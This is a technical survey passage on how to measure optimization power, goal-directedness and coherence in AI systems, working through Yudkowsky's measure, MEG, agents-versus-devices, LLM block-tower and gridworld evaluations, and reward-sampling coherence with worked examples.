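Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it can still converge on √2. The published code does this from a much smaller basin than the one Flint gives, which is every number that the computer can represent. Each step multiplies the estimate x by 1.008 − 0.004x², so an estimate of −1 leads to −√2, and an estimate of 0 never changes. From 16, the first step overshoots to about −0.26, and the program then settles on −√2. From 23, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers are too large for the computer. The smaller basin does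 not contradict Flint's definition, because Flint says that every basin has an edge.

### A thermostat and a bowl

Suppose a room can be at any of 21 temperature levels, all equally likely without a thermostat. With the thermostat on, the room always ends up in a band of three levels, which the owner likes equally and prefers to all the others. The probability of doing this well by chance is 3/21, so the thermostat's optimization power is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

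The temperature levels can be replaced with 21 positions along a line, and the thermostat with a bowl whose lowest part covers the middle three. A ball released anywhere rolls into those three. If we prefer them and take all 21 positions as equally likely without the bowl, the ball also scores 2.8 bits. A ball that starts in the middle three positions and stays there because of walls on either side gets the same score. The walled ball is a one-dimensional version of an example Flint takes from Daniel Filan, in which a bottle cap confines water to a small part of the space it could otherwise occupy.

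Flint's definition includes the thermostat and the bowl but excludes the walled ball, because the ball's basin is no larger than its target and the ball does not return if we lift it over a wall. Flint has other ways to distinguish the thermostat from the bowl. One is robustness, the range of perturbations that a system can overcome. A robot moving a ball to the bottom of a valley can carry it over a barrier that would stop it from rolling, so the valley with the robot is more robust than the valley alone. Another is retargetability, whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target. The thermostat is easier to retarget because turning its dial is enough, while the bowl would have to be reshaped.

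Yudkowsky's measure distinguishes the thermostat from the bowl only if we choose different baselines for them. If we include the bowl in the baseline as part of the landscape, the ball reaches the bottom with probability 1 even without an optimizer, so the bowl scores 0 bits. But we could include the thermostat in the baseline too, and it would also score 0. Choosing the baseline therefore decides which object counts as the optimizer. Altair makes a similar point about space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. Their final positions are surprising only to someone who doesn't know the crater is there. A commenter on a later post argued that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem".

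The score also depends on the owner's preference ordering. If the owner likes the middle level of the band best and the two on either side equally well, the middle level scores log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, and the others still score 2.8. A thermostat that reaches the three equally often then averages 3.3 bits, though its behaviour has not changed. Grouping the temperature levels differently can also change the score. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the more basic problem that, outside such toy systems, it is unclear what a "random try" would be. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimization powers for most real problems, and presents the measure as an ideal to approximate.

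Some defenders accept that the bowl counts as an optimizer. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail accepts that systems with attractors are optimizers, even very simple ones, and says that agents are the more interesting class. This position is consistent, but it means that optimization power does not measure agency, so some other property has to distinguish agents from bowls.

Yudkowsky adds the condition that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so helps us predict it better than a mechanical description would. If a coin always lands heads, we can predict it without saying that it wants to. The condition excludes the ball, because we can predict its path from gravity and the shape of the bowl. It also excludes the thermostat for anyone who has seen the wiring diagram. Yudkowsky recognizes that the condition depends on the observer, and that a sufficiently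 powerful mind might predict humans without attributing preferences to them.

### From orderings to utilities

A preference ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. It also makes a system hard to score over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that we cannot average ranks over the steps of a trajectory and can only pick a quantile, such as the worst or median state.

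In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for a measure that uses utilities, numbers that represent how much better one outcome is than another. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the measure should stay the same if we add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive number. This requirement rules out dividing the gain in expected utility by the baseline expected utility, an idea based on an earlier proposal by Altair. If the thermostat's band has utility 1 and every other level has utility 0, the gain is 6/7 and the baseline is 1/7, which gives a score of 6. Adding 1 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the score to 0.75.

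MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried another adaptation of Yudkowsky's measure. They subtracted the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility, calculated what fraction of the baseline's expected utility then came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took the negative logarithm. They wanted the second best of three outcomes to score more when it was nearly as good as the best. But it always scores 0 bits, because the worst outcome now contributes nothing to the expected utility and the other two account for all of it.

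They rejected the measure for a different reason, believing that adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a terrible utility could make the score arbitrarily low. Adding such an outcome actually raises the score, which is still a fault, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best one scores 0.93 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, it scores 1.58 bits. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the differences between the real ones matter less, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's original value of log₂ 3.

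### Six conditions and an impossibility

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down formal conditions for a measure that depends on a baseline distribution, the distribution an action achieves, and a utility function.

1. The measure varies continuously with all three inputs.
2. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number does not change it.
3. Adding a constant to the utilities does not change it.
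4. It is zero when expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. It is higher when the achieved expected utility is higher.
6. If an action is a random mixture of two others, its score is the corresponding average of their scores.

Yudkowsky's measure fails some of these, including the fifth. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best and worst outcomes each half the time has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

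MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure satisfying all six conditions must be the gain in expected utility, in some unit. The sixth condition makes the measure an average of scores for individual outcomes, and the fifth ensures that these scores rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the scores are the utilities, apart from a change of unit and zero point, and the fourth condition fixes the zero point. This is an impossibility result only if we add a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not merely restate expected utility.

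Taken literally, the six conditions contradict one another. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number must not change the score. As that number shrinks toward 0, the utilities approach a state in which every outcome is worth 0, where the score has to be 0. By continuity, the score must also be 0 for the original utilities, whatever the action achieved, which violates the fifth condition. A reader had already prompted the exclusion of multiplication by zero itself, but continuity reintroduces the problem. If we exclude anyone who is indifferent between all outcomes, we can satisfy all six conditions by dividing the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst utilities.

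Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a measure that does not satisfy the sixth condition. It is the smallest change to the baseline, measured by KL divergence, that would achieve at least as much expected utility. The table compares it with the other measures on three thermostats, again with a utility of 1 inside the band and 0 outside.

| Measure | 3 levels of 21, always reached | 3 levels of 21, reached 99% of the time | 3 levels of 2,100, always reached |
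|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes | 2.81 bits | 2.78 bits | 9.45 bits |
| Gain in expected utility | 0.857 | 0.847 | 0.999 |
| Garrabrant's measure | infinite | 5.1 bits | infinite |
| Garrabrant's measure, KL divergence reversed | 2.81 bits | 2.70 bits | 9.45 bits |

The gain in expected utility barely changes when the target becomes a hundred times narrower, so it is poorly suited to counting improbable outcomes. Garrabrant's measure is infinite for any perfect thermostat, because the baseline assigns some probability to temperatures that the thermostat never allows. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the same figure as Yudkowsky's measure for the perfect thermostats. None of these measures can distinguish the thermostat from the bowl, because they depend only on how probable and how desirable the outcomes are.

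### Freezing the thermostat

Systems can reach the same outcome through different mechanisms, and a measure needs information about the mechanism to tell them apart. In a series of posts, one blogger proposed such a measure and computed it for several simulated systems. We divide a system into parts A and B, make a small change to B, and see how much of the change remains later. We then repeat the run with A frozen, meaning that A behaves exactly as it would have without the change. If A normally corrects changes to B, more of the change will remain when A is frozen. The score is the natural logarithm of the amount that remains with A frozen divided by the amount that remains with A unfrozen. The measure requires no preference ordering or baseline distribution, but someone still has to choose the parts and the change.

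The blogger first simulated a room that starts at 35 degrees and a thermostat set to 25. At each step, the thermostat removes 1% of the gap it last measured. After 1,000 steps, the effect of a small change to the starting temperature has shrunk by a factor of about 25,000. With the thermostat frozen, the effect does not shrink, so the score is about 10.1 nats. Doubling the thermostat's strength roughly doubles the score, and adding a large regular swing in temperature makes no difference.

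A more realistic thermostat, with limited power, can score 0 even when running at full power. When the room is far from the set temperature, the thermostat runs at full power whether or not the temperature has changed slightly, so freezing it makes no difference. The blogger therefore added up the fraction of each small change that the thermostat removed, over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. For a thermostat that could move the temperature by 1 degree per unit of time, the total after 10 units was 19.96 degrees. This is close to the expected 20, since the thermostat can bring the temperature 10 degrees closer to the set temperature from either side. Halving the power gave 9.98.

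The measure also produced a less expected result in the Lorenz system, three linked equations known for their chaotic behaviour. At a setting where all three variables settle to zero, the score for the first variable's effect on the second was negative. Near zero, a small change to the second variable shrinks by about 63% per unit of time if the first is frozen, but by only about 17% if the first can respond, so the first variable slows the return to equilibrium. Flint's definition would count the whole system as optimizing, but it does not identify parts that work against the rest. In a different run, however, the new measure's ratio became negative, and its logarithm was a complex number.

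The blogger did not try a ball in a bowl, but we can work out its score. If part A is the bowl's shape, freezing it changes nothing, because the shape was already constant. The bowl then scores 0 and the thermostat scores 10, as we would expect. But if we describe the same bowl with the force on the ball as a separate variable and freeze that instead, the ball no longer corrects for a push, and the bowl's score is positive.

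### Definitions in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* also formalizes Flint's ideas for Conway's Game of Life. It defines a pattern as robust for a target set, within a set of surroundings, if the board reaches the target set when the pattern starts in any of those surroundings. The main example is an eater, a pattern that can destroy a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) and then recover its original shape. Its target is a board empty except for the eater. A pattern is retargetable if small changes to it produce patterns robust for different targets. For example, rotating a gun that fires gliders into one quarter of the board can make it fire into another.

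The post gives no scores for these patterns. A stronger optimizer should reach a smaller target from a larger set of surroundings. The post mentions measuring size by counting the boards in a set or by the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but it does not identify a clearly correct measure.

Working through examples nevertheless led the authors to withdraw one of them. They had counted the empty board as an optimizing system because it becomes empty again after somebody adds a few cells that soon die. They then noticed that every finite pattern recovers in the same way if the added cells are far enough from it, so their criterion would have counted every finite pattern as an optimizing system.

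In the comments on the post, a co-author described the empty board's basin as all boards with no group of more than three live cells. A single run of the Game of Life refutes this, because three live cells in a row switch between horizontal and vertical forever, and three in an L shape become a two-by-two square that never changes.

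## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: predicting a gridworld policy from a goal

Optimization power does not distinguish a thermostat from a bowl. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a different criterion, by which we are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. We can predict a system's behavior from its construction and the laws of physics, which he calls the physical stance, or we can treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible, which he calls the intentional stance. Yudkowsky's condition on attributing preferences follows the same idea. Two groups have since turned the idea into a calculation and tried it in gridworlds.

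### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent is a system that we describe by the function it optimizes. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

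In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld, a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons, and its path is explained as that of either a device or an agent. A device reacts to what is in front of it (six possibilities) and to its own last move (four), which gives 24 situations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. Each explanation assigns a probability to the observed path, averaged over all the devices or all the agents. The two are compared by the negative logarithm of this probability, measured in nats, and the explanation with the lower value is preferred. Both have equal prior probability, so the difference between the two values is the logarithm of the odds.

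| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if goals can switch | Depends on the agent model |
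| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. For the wall-follower, the two explanations' log losses differ by 25.5 nats, but Orseau and colleagues report a difference of 17.2, so at least one figure is wrong. The verdict is the same with both. Neither explanation fits the random path well, since guessing each move with probability 1/4 would give a lower log loss of 138.6 nats.

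These verdicts match intuition, but the experimenters steered the triangle themselves and describe some of the paths as typical of a device. They also admit that one might say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls". That was not one of the four goals, so the wall-follower could be classified as an agent only if it resembled a balloon-seeker.

The path that changes direction was a harder test. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scores almost 28 nats below the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues therefore let agents switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the agent explanation then scores 34 nats higher than the device explanation. This change had independent support, because psychologists had observed that people often switch goals partway. But a critic could enlarge the class of devices too, so the result depends on how far each class is enlarged.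 In the ideal version of the theory, the devices include every computable rule, including programs that simulate agents. The agent explanation's advantage can then never exceed the fixed length of such a simulator's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing slow programs to weaken this effect.

### From a goal to a prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares the intentional stance with chance instead of with a device. In the paper's running example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small gridworld, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

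The calculation starts from a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Here, which side the cheese is on (S) influences the mouse's move (D), and both influence whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). We then treat D as a decision and choose a candidate utility function that depends on T, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next we need to predict the mouse's behaviour from this goal. MacDermott and colleagues consider every expected utility that a mouse could attain, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, so that a clumsy mouse can still count as having a goal. For each level of expected utility, they take the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain exactly that level. Choosing this policy means assuming nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the policy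 is to go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on.

From this family, we pick the policy that best predicts what the mouse does, meaning the one that gives its actual moves the highest average log-probability. We then subtract the average log-probability that a uniformly random guess would give them. In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

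where π′ ranges over the family, the sum covers all decisions, a is the action the system takes in state s, and n is the number of actions available.

In an MDP, each member of the family corresponds to one value of β, the rationality parameter. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected utility after taking it, adjusted for the randomness of later choices. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random. As β grows the policy approaches an optimal one, and as β becomes more negative it approaches the worst one. An algorithm computes MEG by adjusting β until the policy predicts as well as it can.

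If we don't know the utility function, we can search over a class of candidates, such as every function a small neural network can represent, and keep the highest score.

### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives the move toward the cheese a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

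The gridworld is the three-cell corridor again, with cheese in place of the charger. For the 80% robot, MEG equals the mutual information score, since 0.278 bits is 0.19 nats. The two measures differ for the lopsided robot, which tosses a coin when the charger is on the right. Its mutual information is higher than the 80% robot's, at 0.22 nats, but its MEG is only 0.13 nats, because MEG depends only on the success rate here. Among robots that succeed at least half the time, a higher MEG therefore always goes with a higher average reward, which the false conjecture had claimed for mutual information.

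The family of policies solves a problem with an older method from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour. The older method uses the same exponential formula but fixes β at 1. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change what the mouse wants, but it raises the predicted probability that the mouse goes to the cheese from 0.881 to 0.982. MacDermott and colleagues report that the average log-probability of the mouse's moves then rises from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse seems more goal-directed toward the doubled utilities than toward the original ones.

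These two figures are for the mouse that always succeeds, but the MEG of 0.19 that the paper gives alongside them is for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the figure from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing at random. So the figure depends on the scale of the utilities for both mice. MEG avoids this problem because β halves when the utilities double.

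The mouse example is also a counterexample to a rival definition. Kenton and colleagues had earlier proposed a procedure for finding agents in causal models that label some variables as mechanisms. Their procedure finds an agent in one diagram of the example but not in another, though the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

### Bad mice, long mazes and a faulty proof

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the same as one that always gets it. The proof of scale invariance holds for multiplication by any nonzero number, so MEG cannot distinguish a utility function from its negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be accidental, and failing every time is as unlikely as succeeding every time. The two cases can be distinguished by giving a minus sign to the scores of policies that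 do worse than random.

MEG also grows with the size of the problem. Its upper limit is the sum of ln n over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one. An 80% mouse that faces four separate pieces of cheese scores 0.77 nats (4 × 0.19), which is higher than the score of a perfect mouse that faces one. This makes sense if MEG is an amount of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, but we can't compare scores between environments without adjusting for the number of decisions.

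Goal-directedness has a lower limit of 0. A reader who reviewed the paper online pointed out that the original proof was invalid, because the quality of a prediction has no lower limit. If we predict that a mouse always gets the cheese and it misses even once, the average log-probability is minus infinity. One of the paper's authors agreed that the proof was "nonsense" but thought the claim was true, and posted a correction. The uniformly random policy always belongs to the family and scores exactly 0, so the best member of the family cannot score less.

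A reader can find this mistake by checking the argument, but the paper's experiments could not have caught it, because the bound itself is true. If the bound had been false, a run might have produced a negative score, just as Gillen and Harwood's search exposed the false theorem about resampling.

The same reader wondered whether MEG rises smoothly as a policy improves, and the author thought, from memory, that it does for policies better than random. We can confirm this for any MDP with a known utility function. For a given β, the log-probability of each action is β times the difference between the value of the action and the value of the state. When we sum these over an episode, the intermediate values cancel on average, leaving β times the policy's expected utility minus a term that depends on β and the environment but not on the policy. So two policies with the same expected utility always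 have the same MEG. MEG is 0 at the random policy's expected utility and never falls as expected utility moves further from that value in either direction.

MEG for a known utility function measures performance on a different scale. It equals the smallest KL divergence from random behaviour among policies that perform as well as the one being measured. This is Garrabrant's measure of optimization with the KL divergence reversed and a random actor as the baseline.

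### On the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, an existing gridworld of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square higher than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For each policy, they computed MEG for this reward and for an unknown utility function, represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

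The first experiment used policies that take the best action except for a fraction ε of the time, when they act at random.

| ε | MEG, known reward (nats) | MEG, unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores fall as the policy becomes more random, a result MacDermott and colleagues describe as predictable. For the known reward, the score had to fall if more randomness brings the policy's expected reward closer to that of a random policy. An increase could have exposed a programming error but not a fault in the definition. The small rise at the end, from 0.001 to 0.008, may be numerical error, or a policy that acts randomly 90% of the time may do slightly worse than a fully random one.

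The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1, the policy still pursues the reward 90% of the time, yet its measured goal-directedness is more than ten times as high for some other utility function as for the reward it was built for. The cliff may explain this. A few random steps onto it sharply lower the policy's expected reward, and the first column depends only on expected reward. The neural network can find a utility function that penalizes these steps less and so predicts the policy better.

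In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal to as many as four squares. They measured the goal-directedness of an optimal policy for each version.

| Goal squares | MEG, known reward (nats) | MEG, unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The prediction was that an easier goal would give a lower score for the known reward, because more policies do well on it and success is weaker evidence of trying. This failed at the last step, where the goal grows from three squares to four and the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9, although the paper's text describes a decrease. An optimal policy's score depends on how much choice the reward leaves it. A new goal square can reduce that choice by making one action strictly better than others that used to be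 equally good. The algorithm may also have stopped too early, since the best β for an optimal policy is infinite.

The score for an unknown utility function stays high throughout. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent heads for the nearest goal squares even when others are available, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the true reward does. When they plotted where the agent spends its time in a grid with four goal squares, it stayed in the same part of the goal.

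In the first row, the best utility function the network found scored 34.3 on average. If the network can represent the true reward, that score should have been at least 37.8, so the search fell short by at least 3.5 nats. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm gives only a lower bound in such cases, and the gap here suggests how loose that bound can be.

Every policy in both experiments was either optimal for some reward or a noisy copy of such a policy. A policy with no obvious goal would have been a better test. One example is a system that circles forever around a two-by-two block of open cells. A utility function that rewards being in the block makes two of the four possible moves optimal at each step, so the unknown-utility score is at least ln 2 for each step that matters, or roughly 17 nats over 25 steps. Orseau and colleagues classify circling as the behaviour of a device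 because a simple reactive rule predicts it better than a goal does. MEG cannot classify it that way, because it compares the goal-based prediction only with chance. For the same reason, a weathervane that points with the wind gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats when there are two possible wind directions.

The score also depends on which variables we choose and how finely we divide the actions or outcomes. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues add that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ only in a first move that leads them to different parts of the environment.

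### Language models that stop measuring

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG mix goal-directedness with capability. Everitt is also an author of the MEG paper, and the objection is exactly right for a known utility function, where the score depends only on performance. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

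(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance).

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly. In one task, a language model builds the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 16.25. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 16.2 centimetres but its towers average 15.9, it gains 0.9 of a possible 1.2 centimetres over a random pair, so it scores 0.75.

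To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues had it only measure blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which an agent making errors of that size picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build the towers despite random disturbances, and do all of this with unknown heights. The tests took place in March and April 2025 and covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of them is still among the leading models.

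No model clearly reached a score of 1 on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when building was the whole task but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so they received lower scores. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

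This test could have failed in several ways. If the scores had all been 1, the new measure would have detected nothing, and if they had been above 1, the researchers would have underestimated the models' abilities. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether longer conversations explained the drop in measuring and found that they did not. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including a separate one that recorded whether they rebuilt a tower after it fell.

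The method assumes that models use more of their ability on the small tasks than on the large ones. A model that underused its ability equally on both would score 1. One reader already put the two best models above 95%, so the scores leave little room for improvement. Training may also have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short, that compete with careful measurement.

### A useless key

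*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used gridworlds, to test GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

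Arghal and colleagues then tested whether a useless key would distract the model. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. A measure based only on the stated goal would count these detours as incompetence, while a search over utility functions might find a second goal. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games.

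To separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals, a small neural network was trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% to 75% of the cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from mistaken beliefs about the grid rather than the lack of a goal. Chance must account for some of these matches, because two of the four moves often bring an agent closer to its goal. On average, the model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one, which casts some doubt on whether the reconstruction shows what the model believes.

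In the most direct test, Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to see whether its choices changed. The choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and then only at certain positions in the text, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the map they decoded to make its choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internal activity can objectively measure goal-directedness.

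## Coherence: asking whether a policy looks like an optimal one

MEG gives every deterministic policy the maximum score if the goal can refer to the policy's own actions, and reward functions in an MDP have the same problem. Any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for each action it prescribes and 0 for any other. The robot that always runs away from its charger, for example, is optimal if the reward is for running away. So every policy counts as coherent if coherence only requires being optimal for some reward function.

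AI Impacts argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a system actually has, so being able to rationalize its behaviour doesn't show that it is coherent. That seems right, but preferences and beliefs are hard to inspect. A 2024 project mentored by the AI researcher Richard Ngo looked for a measure that needs only the policy and its environment.

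### Counting the rewards that fit

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose an action at random for every state. The other is to draw a random reward function, find the policies that are optimal for it, and pick one of those at random. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio

C(π) = P(π | draw a reward, then optimize) / P(π | choose actions at random).

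If there are N deterministic policies, random choice produces each with probability 1/N, so C(π) is N times the probability that the reward draw produces π. A policy equally likely under the reward draw and random choice scores 1, and a policy that is almost never optimal scores close to 0. The average over all N policies is 1.

In the basic version, each transition gets an independent random reward, uniform between −1 and 1. Xu, Ngo and Soto also wanted to favour simple reward functions, since a complicated one can be made to fit any policy. They treat a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning that most transitions have zero reward. To sample one, they pick a number k at random, give random rewards to k transitions and set the rest to zero.

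The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a more general definition of agency. For a given goal, a policy's score is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy at that goal, minus the length of the shortest description of the goal. The policy's agency is its highest score across all goals. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so sparsity is a practical substitute.

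### Two states and four policies

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. There are four deterministic policies: settle in A (stay in A, move from B), settle in B, always move, and always stay. The discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, is just below 1, so only the long-run average reward matters.

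We draw four independent rewards, one for each transition. An agent can stay in A forever, stay in B forever, or alternate between them and earn the average of the two rewards for moving. One of these three options has the highest reward per step, and the optimal policy reaches it from either state. A policy that stays put in both states is therefore never optimal, because an agent in the worse state would gain by moving.

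We can rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1 without changing which policy is optimal. Let M be the average of the two rewards for moving. Always moving is optimal when both rewards for staying are below M, which has probability M² for a given M. The overall probability is therefore the expected value of M², which is the variance of M plus the square of its mean, or 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24. Each of the two settling policies is optimal with half the remaining probability, or 17/48. Since random choice produces each policy with probability 1/4, coherence is 4 × 17/48 = 17/12 for each settling policy, 4 × 7/24 = 7/6 for always moving, and 0 for staying in both states.

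These figures change if we attach the rewards to the two states. Then an agent that always moves collects the average of the two rewards, which is less than the better one, so its coherence falls to 0. Other priors change the figures differently.

| Policy | Rewards on all transitions | Rewards on states | Reward on one random transition | Rewards on all transitions, discount 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
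| Settle in A, or settle in B | 17/12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always move | 7/6 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Stay in both | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

When only one transition has a reward, always moving is the most coherent policy. If that reward is positive and falls on a move, the agent has to circle back to collect it again. The prior over rewards therefore determines whether an agent that circles forever is more coherent than one that settles, less coherent, or not coherent at all. The definition doesn't specify a prior, and Xu, Ngo and Soto accept that their choices are somewhat arbitrary.

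They also remark that many policies will have a coherence of 0 when only one transition has a reward. This can't happen when rewards are drawn from −1 to 1, because half the draws are penalties, and any policy that avoids the penalized transition is optimal. In a deterministic MDP with at least two actions in every state, the penalties alone give every policy a coherence of exactly 1/2. The remark would be correct if all rewards were positive.

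The last column of the table is for an agent that cares only about the next reward. Each state's best action is then an independent coin toss, so all four policies are equally likely. Xu, Ngo and Soto argue that short-sighted agents will tend to have low coherence, and this example supports their claim. Under the far-sighted version of the measure, short-sighted agents average 1, the same as random policies, while far-sighted agents average about 1.34. But the measure depends only on the policy, not on how the agent plans, so a short-sighted agent that happens to settle in A gets the full 17/12.

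### From a ratio to a classifier

An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. Estimating the coherence of one of them by drawing reward functions and counting would take a very large number of draws, since most draws make some other policy optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto estimate the ratio indirectly. Suppose we toss a fair coin and generate a policy from a random reward if it lands heads, or by random choice if it lands tails. Let R be the probability that the reward method produces π, and U the probability that random choice does. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the coin landed heads, given that we see π, is

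p = ½R / (½R + ½U) = R / (R + U).

Dividing p by 1 − p gives R/U, which is the coherence of π. A classifier that learns to tell the two kinds of policy apart therefore also estimates coherence, if its probabilities are accurate.

In the two-state example with rewards on all transitions, an ideal classifier would give settling in A a probability of 17/29, or about 0.59. It would guess the source of a policy correctly only 62.5% of the time, because both methods often produce the same policies, so low accuracy doesn't mean that a classifier has failed. A classifier with high accuracy can still give the wrong ratio for a particular policy, since accuracy only measures how often its probabilities fall on the right side of 0.5.

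### Self-loops in random environments

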